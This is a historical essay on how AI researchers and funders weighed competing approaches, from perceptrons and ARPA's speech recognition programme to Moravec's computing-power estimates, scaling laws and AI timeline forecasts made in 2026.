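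Hardware was another obstacle. Rosenblatt called motor-driven weights intolerable for very large systems, and the biggest machine Widrow's group built had only 1,000 weights. Researchers could instead simulate networks on a digital computer, but SRI did not get one for this purpose until June 1964, late in the project. ARPA's favoured laboratories, meanwhile, had privileged access to the best machines. A method's standing therefore affected who could use the available hardware.

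Rosenblatt's publicity did not help. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", although the learning rule he published two years later needed somebody to supply the right answers. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The demonstration behind these reports was a computer simulation that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, with 97% accuracy. Rosenblatt later complained about the newspapers, but he had made some of the predictions himself.

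### How "one layer cannot" became "networks are finished"

Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's theorems did not justify abandoning neural networks as a whole. In his account, researchers concluded otherwise because symbolic AI had by then gained institutional support, funding and authority. He repeats the argument in a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, which distinguishes the official verdict on the debate from the views of specialists, who still interpreted the evidence differently.

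There is good evidence that symbolic AI had this authority. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* notes that four of the eleven people honoured in the first decade of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who had founded the three leading American AI laboratories. The same article reports that other researchers cited work on networks more than symbolic work until the early 1960s, and much less in the 1970s and 1980s. The AI community grew steadily during the 1970s, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, also in Communications, so a general slump in AI does not explain the change.

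But Olazaran assumes from the start that the winning side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, and so can't explain why it ended that way. Under that assumption, no evidence could show that neural networks lost because they didn't work. His interviews are more useful than his theory, because Widrow and Nilsson had good reason to blame Minsky but mostly blamed the difficulty of training a second layer.

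The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. The training examples specify the correct response for each output unit, but not for the hidden units. Backpropagation works backwards through the connections from the output errors to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to them, then adjusts every weight to reduce the total error. The units have to respond gradually rather than switch on or off, so that a small change in a weight makes a small difference to the result.

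One of the best-known early networks trained this way, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. It had about 18,000 connections and trained for roughly 12 hours on a minicomputer. It reached 95% accuracy on the words it had practised and 78% on new text from the same speaker. By one count, the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. DARPA considered a $390 million programme and approved a $33 million exploratory one. One of its goals was to compare networks with conventional methods.

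The revival refuted the "intuitive judgement" about extra layers, at least as a guide to what was worth studying. Its implications for the 1960s are less clear. Interest returned soon after a training method appeared, as would be expected if the lack of one had been the main obstacle. Papert rejected this explanation and attributed the revival to cultural fashion. He wrote that the new demonstrations ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. He meant to belittle the revival, but if he was right, neglect had delayed the field by more than a decade. He even told Olazaran that anyone who had wanted to work on backpropagation in those years would not have got much funding.

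Paul Werbos's experience partly supports Papert. Werbos developed a closely related method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and tried without success to interest people in using it for neural networks. But Papert exaggerated how obvious the idea was, since Widrow had the motive and the mathematics to find it in the early 1960s and did not.

### The four tests for bias

The critics' dismissal of neural networks was defensible in 1965, when little evidence contradicted it. Nobody could show them a reliable way to train a network with several layers, and the people best placed to find one had tried and failed. The dismissal is harder to defend after 1974, when such a method existed but few people in AI wanted to hear about it.

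Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned performance rather than appearance, as did Papert's later complaint that networks, like "brute force" search programs, cope very badly as problems get larger. Their motives were more mixed. In the book, they wrote of a "therapeutic compulsion" to protect AI from a holistic misconception, the idea that a machine could store what it learned throughout its connections rather than in any particular place. They were objecting to a style of explanation, so a network that worked well would not have answered the objection.

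ARPA and the leading laboratories did not hold symbolic programs to the same standard as neural networks. The Logic Theorist did well on textbook theorems, but according to Communications of the ACM, its techniques disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other problems. Perceptrons had also worked on easy problems and done worse on hard ones. Symbolic AI received embarrassing publicity too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which he denied having said. Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but was glad of the attention it brought Shakey. The symbolic laboratories did have more working programs to show, so the evidence was not quite equal, but exaggeration and poor results on larger problems cannot explain why only neural networks lost their standing.

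Researchers and funders changed their opinion quickly once the evidence changed, within about two years of 1986, but Minsky hardly changed his. In *The problem with perceptrons*, recorded in January 2011, he said it was a "false rumor" that a new way of training had overcome the limits he and Papert had found. He was wrong about pictures of a fixed size, since a large enough layered network can count the objects in them. He was right that such a network has to grow with the picture, whereas a program that can repeat its steps does not. He also complained that nobody had made further progress in understanding what layered networks cannot do, because everyone believed the rumour.

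## What did funders do when the simplest speech recogniser won?

Neural networks had produced few good results by the late 1960s, so their loss of funding is weak evidence of prejudice. Speech recognition is a better test. In 1976, a fairly simple program performed best in a five-year government research effort, and the agency that had funded the effort did not continue it.

### John Pierce's two verdicts

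John Pierce, an engineer and research executive at Bell Labs, had already shown how much one respected scientist's judgement could affect funding. He chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which examined machine translation for the US government. In 1966 the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government then cut most of its funding for the field.

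Three years later Pierce turned to speech in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," he wrote in the abstract, which is reproduced in IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021). He compared people in the field to "mad inventors". *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Listeners guess much of what they think they hear, so Pierce inferred that a machine could not recognise general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

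According to Furui, Pierce's letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Labs, so his position may have mattered more than his argument.

### ARPA's five-year programme

Pierce had no such power over ARPA. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started a programme called Speech Understanding Research against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Bill Woods, who led the work at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), said that Roberts asked for it in three years, and that his advisers told him this was impossible and offered a reduced version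 in five (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975).

The advisers, including Allen Newell, set targets that anyone could check. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists them. The system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A misrecognised word did not count as a misunderstanding if the system still interpreted the request correctly.

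Roberts committed $3 million a year. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the System Development Corporation (SDC), the Stanford Research Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built systems, and several other laboratories studied the sounds of speech to support this work.

An early experiment encouraged the researchers to rely on expert knowledge. Woods told the 1975 meeting that specialists had tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. They misidentified about a quarter of the individual sounds, even though they could name several possibilities. When they could also look up matching words on a computer and use what they knew of grammar and meaning, they identified 96% of the words. Pierce and ARPA's researchers therefore agreed that a listener needs knowledge of the language, but they disagreed about whether a machine could handle a narrow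 task with only a small amount of it.

### Hearsay-II and Harpy

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built two systems for the same task, answering spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. A typical question was "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?"

Hearsay-II divided the work among about ten expert modules. One knew about sounds, for example, another about syllables and another about grammar. The modules never communicated directly. Each read and wrote guesses on a shared data structure called the blackboard, which had separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Erman and Lesser (1978), in *Hearsay-II*, describe how it worked:

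1. A module divides the signal into segments and posts several possible labels for each.
2. Other modules combine these into possible syllables and then words, each with a rating and a position in time.
3. The grammar module looks for neighbouring words that could form a phrase, and predicts which words might come before or after them.
4. The word module checks those predictions against the sound, which may raise or lower the ratings.
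5. A scheduler estimates which waiting task would be most useful and runs it. More than 200 tasks were often waiting.

The system could start from whichever words it had recognised most clearly, as a person might. It stopped when a set of guesses described the whole utterance well enough.

Harpy did most of its computation before anyone spoke. Its designer, Bruce Lowerre, had compared two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, the first Hearsay (the predecessor of Hearsay-II) and James Baker's Dragon, as he explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Dragon represented all its knowledge as a single network of possible sounds, with a probability for each step, and searched every path through it. It got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay, but was five to ten times slower.

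Lowerre kept Dragon's single network, dropped the step probabilities and stopped searching every path. Harpy's network combined the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and how sounds change where words meet. Each complete path represented one permitted way of saying one permitted sentence. Harpy moved through the signal from left to right, compared each segment with stored patterns and extended the paths that matched. At each point it kept the best path and any close competitors and discarded the rest for good, a method now called beam search.

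A simplified example with whole words shows why the competitors matter. Suppose the grammar allows only "till noon", "tell Bob" and "call Bob", and that a lower score means a closer match to the sound.

| Path | Score after first word | Score after second word |
|---|---|---|
| till noon | 1 | 8 |
| tell Bob | 2 | 3 |
| call Bob | 6 | Discarded |

If Harpy keeps every path within three points of the best, it drops "call" after the first word but keeps both "till" and "tell". The second word sounds much more like "Bob" than "noon", so "tell Bob" wins. A program that kept only the best path would have been left with "till". But if the speaker really said "call", Harpy cannot recover it, whereas Dragon would still have that path.

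Harpy is therefore an awkward example of brute force. It threw away most of the possibilities, as Shannon had wanted a chess program to do, and it contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge about English. It was simple in that all its knowledge had one form and one procedure searched it, with no scheduler to select among experts.

Harpy was also better at the task. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), by the programme's steering committee, reports that it got 91% of sentences from five speakers right. Reddy gives a higher figure, probably because he counts sentences that Harpy understood despite a mistaken word. The figures for Hearsay-II conflict. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reports that it interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. Reddy gives a lower figure for Hearsay-II with the grammar that Harpy used, even though the sentences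 came from the training data.

| | Hearsay-II | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers tested | One | Five |
| Sentences understood | 90% (Erman and colleagues) or 84% (Reddy) | 95% (Reddy) |
| Speed | 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy | About ten times faster than the target |

### Why the money stopped

Roberts had intended to follow the first five years with five more, but ARPA ended the programme in 1976. The National Research Council attributes this to a dispute over the tests. Nobody had settled in advance exactly how to measure performance, so people at ARPA and in AI could disagree about whether Harpy had met the targets. Some ARPA managers believed the programme had failed.

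The participants who wrote about the programme at the time disagreed with those managers. Reddy, describing his own group's success, called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. The armed services and ARPA paid Wayne Lea to review the programme in 1977. He judged in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that Harpy had "substantially met" the goals when Carnegie Mellon demonstrated it on 8 September 1976. Lea had also worked on the programme, though not on Harpy.

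The quarrel can't be the whole explanation, because ARPA was running short of money for speech before there were final results to quarrel about. At the November 1975 meeting, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, the programme's manager, Major Carlstrom, said that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He expected the programme to end within about a year and hoped that other agencies would take over some of the cost. He also said that ARPA wanted to keep the technology moving, so he was hardly looking for an excuse to drop it. A clear success might still have changed the budget.

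There were also reasonable doubts about Harpy's usefulness. Processing one sentence cost about $5 in computer time. Its memory requirements made it hard to extend to vocabularies above 10,000 words, and its network had no path for sentences outside its grammar. BBN's system attempted a much freer form of English and understood only about half of its test sentences. Lea thought that BBN and SDC had been too ambitious to test and refine their systems properly. He pointed out that nobody had a good way to decide whether 50% on a hard task was better than 95% on an easy one. A manager who wanted a machine for real military work could reasonably have preferred either result or found both inadequate.

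### Which design did AI researchers copy?

AI researchers outside speech took more from Hearsay-II than from Harpy. By the time Erman and colleagues wrote their account, others had applied Hearsay-II's design to protein crystallography, image understanding, the interpretation of signals from several sensors and a model of human reading. In 1999 the National Research Council still singled out the blackboard as a significant advance in AI. The 1977 AI conference held a panel on speech (Walker, Erman and colleagues, 1977, *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding*). One of its topics was how to organise research on complex systems that draw on many sources of knowledge, a description that fits Hearsay-II much better than Harpy.

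The field copied Hearsay-II, which looked more human but lost to Harpy. This shows what AI researchers wanted to build next, and is only weak evidence that they thought Harpy's method beneath them. Hearsay-II's designers had built it as a general framework, in which a researcher could add or remove a module without rewriting the others. Someone combining radar with sonar needed that, and did not much care which program was better at answering questions about abstracts. Leading AI researchers also took Harpy seriously. Reddy wrote that it avoided repeated computation "in an elegant way", and Newell published a long study in 1978 of how a human mind might do what Harpy did.

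### Statistics at IBM

IBM kept working on speech after ARPA stopped, and its researchers went further than Harpy in replacing experts' rules. They treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the words with the highest P(A | W) × P(W). The acoustic model gives P(A | W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the language model gives P(W), the probability that someone would say those words.

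Suppose the sound fits "till Bob" with probability 0.3 and "tell Bob" with probability 0.2, but people say "tell Bob" 40 times in 10,000 phrases and "till Bob" only 5 times. Multiplying each probability by the phrase's frequency gives 0.00015 for "till Bob" and 0.0008 for "tell Bob", so the program chooses "tell Bob". It estimates the language model by counting which words follow which in its training text.

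The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which Baker had also used in Dragon. It represents each speech sound as a short chain of states that the program cannot observe directly. Each state has a probability of producing various acoustic measurements, and a probability of repeating or moving on, which allows for slow and fast talkers. Training adjusts these probabilities to make a set of transcribed recordings as probable as possible. Lea had found that every group he visited wanted better analysis of the raw sound, despite decades of work by phoneticians. IBM's method derived from the recordings much of what the phoneticians had been unable to write down. The IBM researcher Robert Mercer summarised the lesson in 1985 as "There is no data like more data," quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

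The method was slow to become useful. James and Janet Baker joined IBM in 1975 and built a recogniser for 1,000 words that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979, impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell something simpler, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a program for dictating ordinary continuous speech. Computers had to become far faster before anyone could use the method on a desktop machine, so neglect cannot explain all of the delay.

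The statisticians were outsiders in AI, but they had funding. IBM paid for years of research, ARPA had supported the original Dragon at Carnegie Mellon, and Dragon Systems won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986.

### Shared tests

DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech in 1984. Because of the earlier quarrel, its managers and the researchers this time agreed on evaluation methods beforehand. KubeDojo credits the programme manager Charles Wayne with organising the new funding around shared evaluation.

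In a shared test, every group trains its system on the same kind of material and then runs it on recordings it has not seen. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that makes one mistake of each kind in a 20-word passage has an error rate of 15%. The same score applies whether a system uses grammar, probability or some other method.

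The National Bureau of Standards helped run annual evaluations, and groups without DARPA funding, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. Similar benchmarks later spread through most of AI. But the Council also reports that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, and that critics saw them as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research. A group whose new idea raised its error rate for three years would have struggled in an annual contest.

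### Prejudice or judgement?

Pierce's 1969 verdict was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Recognisers worked on small vocabularies with few speakers, and general speech recognition did remain out of reach for decades. But he was wrong that it would require something like a native speaker's intelligence. Dragon Systems sold a general dictation program in 1997 that had nothing of the kind. He also mixed a checkable claim about performance with contempt for the people doing the work, and he would have kept that contempt even if their results had been better.

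ARPA's decision is much weaker evidence of bias. Its managers argued about money and about whether Harpy had passed, which are questions of cost and performance. They could not treat the contractors' evidence equally because each laboratory had chosen its own task. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a vocabulary and a grammar, and Harpy, the simpler design, won that comparison fairly clearly.

Opinion among speech researchers followed the results fairly well. Lowerre borrowed Dragon's network within two years of seeing it work, and statistical methods spread quickly once everyone used the same test. ARPA was slower, with eight years between the end of one programme and the start of the next. By 1999 some researchers had begun putting grammar and meaning back into statistical recognisers because this improved them.

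## How did beliefs about computing power affect forecasts of AI?

The Bakers' speech recogniser at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence, so the shortage of computing power was obvious to its builders. In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford, argued that all of AI had the same problem and needed about a million times more computing power. McCarthy replied within weeks that existing computers were good enough and that researchers lacked ideas. The two beliefs lead to very different forecasts, because forecasters can extrapolate the price of computing but can't predict when someone will have a new idea.

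### The dispute of 1976

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with flight. An engineer with a powerful engine can get a clumsy aeroplane into the air and improve it later, but an engineer with a weak engine has to find a nearly perfect design first. He thought AI researchers' computers were like the weak engine. He wrote that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions that were too slow to run, so people spent years looking for efficient methods that might not exist.

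He measured the gap against the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories. His first calculation used human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. It can therefore apply about a thousand operations to each picture.
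3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second on whole pictures.
4. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

Moravec reduced his estimate by a factor of about ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, but vision alone would still require 100,000 PDP-10s. In his second calculation, he assumed that 40 billion neurons could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, so the brain could process up to 40 trillion bits a second. He estimated that a PDP-10 could process at most about ten million bits a second, which again made the brain's capacity millions of times greater.

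McCarthy's memo of 29 May, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), disputes most of this. McCarthy thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He also thought that the current ideas in AI might fail even with a billion times the power. He granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase, but he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

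To support this, he argued that anyone who knew how to make a computer see by brute force could demonstrate it on a single picture and wait for the result. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would finish in about nine hours.

The test is a good challenge to the claim that solutions were "known", but it does not show that slow computers did no harm. In a second essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec described his program for steering a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made it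 another 10 or 100 times slower, so that each trial took days or weeks. A slow computer can run a method that has already been found, but it makes finding one much harder. Moravec still kept the sentence about known solutions in the revised essay, without offering a demonstration.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he revised his estimate twice. For comparison, AI researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from about 1960 until about 1990.

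| Period | How he estimated the brain's power | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Counting switching operations | 10^12 | In about ten years, given enough money |
| Mid-1980s | Scaling up the retina by number of neurons | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | Scaling up the retina by volume | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec chose the retina because scientists knew roughly what it computes, and he knew from robot vision how much computation that takes. An online preview of his book *Robot*, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), gives the arithmetic. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the picture about ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to compute each signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions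 a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied by that to get 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Multiplying by volume assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina. Anders Sandberg questioned this in a published exchange about Moravec's forecast, Hanson's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that the retina is flat, specialised tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. From the connections within the cortex, he roughly estimated 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting switching events was not a very useful measure, although he had made his own first estimate that way.

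Moravec assumed in the same exchange that the cost of computing halves every year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, which is between six and seven halvings, so Sandberg's figure would delay the hardware by less than seven years. A crude estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore give a useful date as long as prices keep falling quickly.

Moravec's first date failed because prices fell more slowly than he expected. The chart in his 1976 essay showed the cost of electronics falling a hundredfold per decade, but he predicted a thousandfold drop over the next decade because he thought cheap microprocessors would speed up the decline. A million dollars would then buy the power of a million small computers by 1986. In the mid-1980s, a machine as powerful as the big AI computers of the 1970s still cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 2004 Moravec remembered his early forecast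 as depending on an effort like the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, far more than the million in the essay.

### Did researchers avoid the subject?

In the 1976 essay, Moravec also tried to explain why so few people agreed with him. He wrote that many researchers in the early days of AI had suspected that their computers were much too small, but had since "swept under the rug" the possibility that this was still true. He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and the fear that admitting this would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding. He also blamed "scientific snobbery". He thought many of the most influential people in the field wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, in which one discovers the laws first, and looked down on anyone who called the remaining problems engineering.

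It is plausible that fear of losing funding kept researchers quiet about how slow their computers were. Lighthill's survey had damaged British AI only three years earlier, and a grant applicant was unlikely to volunteer that the computer was a million times too slow. But Moravec named nobody who had kept quiet for this reason, and McCarthy is a poor example because someone hiding bad news from funders would not have spoken as openly as he did. He stated his disagreement in writing and gave technical reasons. In 1977 he said publicly that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", that the Einsteins had to come first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

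The remark about Einsteins does fit the charge that AI's leaders wanted it to resemble physics. McCarthy also held to his view, writing later in *Basic Questions*, a page of questions and answers, that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to" program them. Evidence could hardly change his mind, since nobody can rule out that a 1970s computer could have run some brilliant program that no one has written.

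His attitude probably did not delay AI by much. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec said the field lacked computing power mainly because it lacked money, and that this attitude was a minor reason. Decades of spending on AI would not have been enough to buy and maintain a serious supercomputer. Nearly all such machines went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers, though chess programmers used some while the makers tested them before delivery to the weapons laboratories. AI's standing relative to physics and defence therefore mattered more here than the standing of brute force within AI.

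The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, the field shouldn't dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have computers as powerful as a human brain in year 20. If the field kept only ten people and spent the rest of the budget on their computers, they would have that hardware in year 14, but ten people could not try enough ideas in that time. On these assumptions, even a drastic change of priorities would bring the hardware only six years sooner, so prejudice against brute force can't explain most of the 20-year wait.

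Hanson's other, stronger objection concerned Moravec's evidence that AI improves along with hardware, which came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided those problems because they seemed to need so much computing, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to need knowledge. Progress on the first group is weak evidence of progress on the second. Moravec partly conceded the point when he replied that most human skill is unconscious and requires both enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge.

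### Were forecasters always too optimistic?

A popular argument against worrying about AI is that experts have always predicted it too soon. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, had encountered this argument while deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI, so Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the original forecasts. He found many overconfident forecasts from 1956 to 1973 (Muehlhauser, 2016). Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994.

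Even in those years opinion varied more than the famous quotations suggest. In the 1972 survey that Michie published, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nobody had built such a machine by 2022, so the largest group was right. The survey doesn't seem to have included a question about how confident people were.

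Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for business. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. His review therefore supports the usual story for about the first 17 years but contradicts it for the next few decades, when most researchers were cautious or silent.

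The collection of forecasts he used contains only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computer power to the level of the brain. This is probably the clearest effect that beliefs about computing had on forecasts. A researcher who thought AI needed more computing power could extend the trend in computing prices, while one who thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs could only say "five to 500 years". People who worried about AI's dangers also used the method. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

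The collection is a weak basis for general conclusions in either direction. About 70% of its 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI papers gave no forecast dates, and that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish any.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

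Scaling means improving a system by adding compute, data and parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) without changing its basic design. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that loss fell predictably, along a smooth curve, as the models grew.

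OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, extended the curve. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun that year, gives the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the compute used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One of these units is a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second. Under this formula, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73. That is the uncertainty of somebody choosing among five or six equally likely continuations. A thousand times more compute would reduce it to 1.24, or between three and four continuations.

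The curve predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. GPT-3 turned out to be able to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that a model of its size would do this.

Moravec's calculation also left out training. He estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the computation needed to train one. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken about a century on a computer performing 10^14 operations a second, the speed Moravec thought equal to a brain's. Because training required so much computation, the large systems came from companies that could pay for thousands of processors rather than from owners of $1,000 computers.

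Google had more money and hardware than OpenAI, but Gwern argued that OpenAI was the one to build GPT-3 because its rivals did not believe in scaling. In his account, Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind expected an intelligent system to have different parts, roughly as a brain does. It accepted that each part would need a lot of compute, but expected to have to find the right algorithms one by one. OpenAI could not win that way against a larger rival, so it bet that a simple design would keep improving with size.

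Money is a much weaker explanation here than in Moravec's time. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which Google could easily have paid. But he was judging the laboratories from outside, by their publications and researchers' posts on Twitter. The laboratories also had respectable reasons for doubt. DeepMind's approach had produced AlphaGo, and Gwern himself had thought the curve was starting to bend and might not justify going far beyond 100 billion parameters. He also emphasized that nobody had announced a comparable model five months after GPT-3, but that is a short time to plan, train and publish one. By 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that both Google laboratories were giving priority to scaling, so their opinion had changed within two years of the evidence.

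Gwern wrongly counted Moravec among the "diehard connectionists" who had foreseen the success of neural networks. Moravec foresaw the hardware but expected a different method to use it, writing in 1998 that more specialised ways of learning seemed "much superior" for robots. Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he had calculated one figure with base-2 logarithms and the other with natural ones. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73.

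His forecasts about companies were worse than his forecasts about models. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many laboratories' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race, and he later added a note admitting that it roughly had. In the 2022 essay he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared a few months later and panicked them into doing so. He now calls this his most important wrong prediction.

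A less conspicuous error in the same essay matters more for safety, because people who trust scaling to remove a weakness have little reason to study it. Gwern expected the largest vision models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, without further research on the problem. In 2025 he noted that this was still unproven and that researchers had abandoned the line of work.

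### The forecasts of late 2026

Recent forecasters still extrapolate, but they increasingly measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

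Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR thought the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Their extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

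The group's forecasts have changed considerably in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. By November, the group thought the effect of AI on research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group clearly responds to evidence, but anyone who plans around its dates should expect them to change again.

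Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo on a podcast, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

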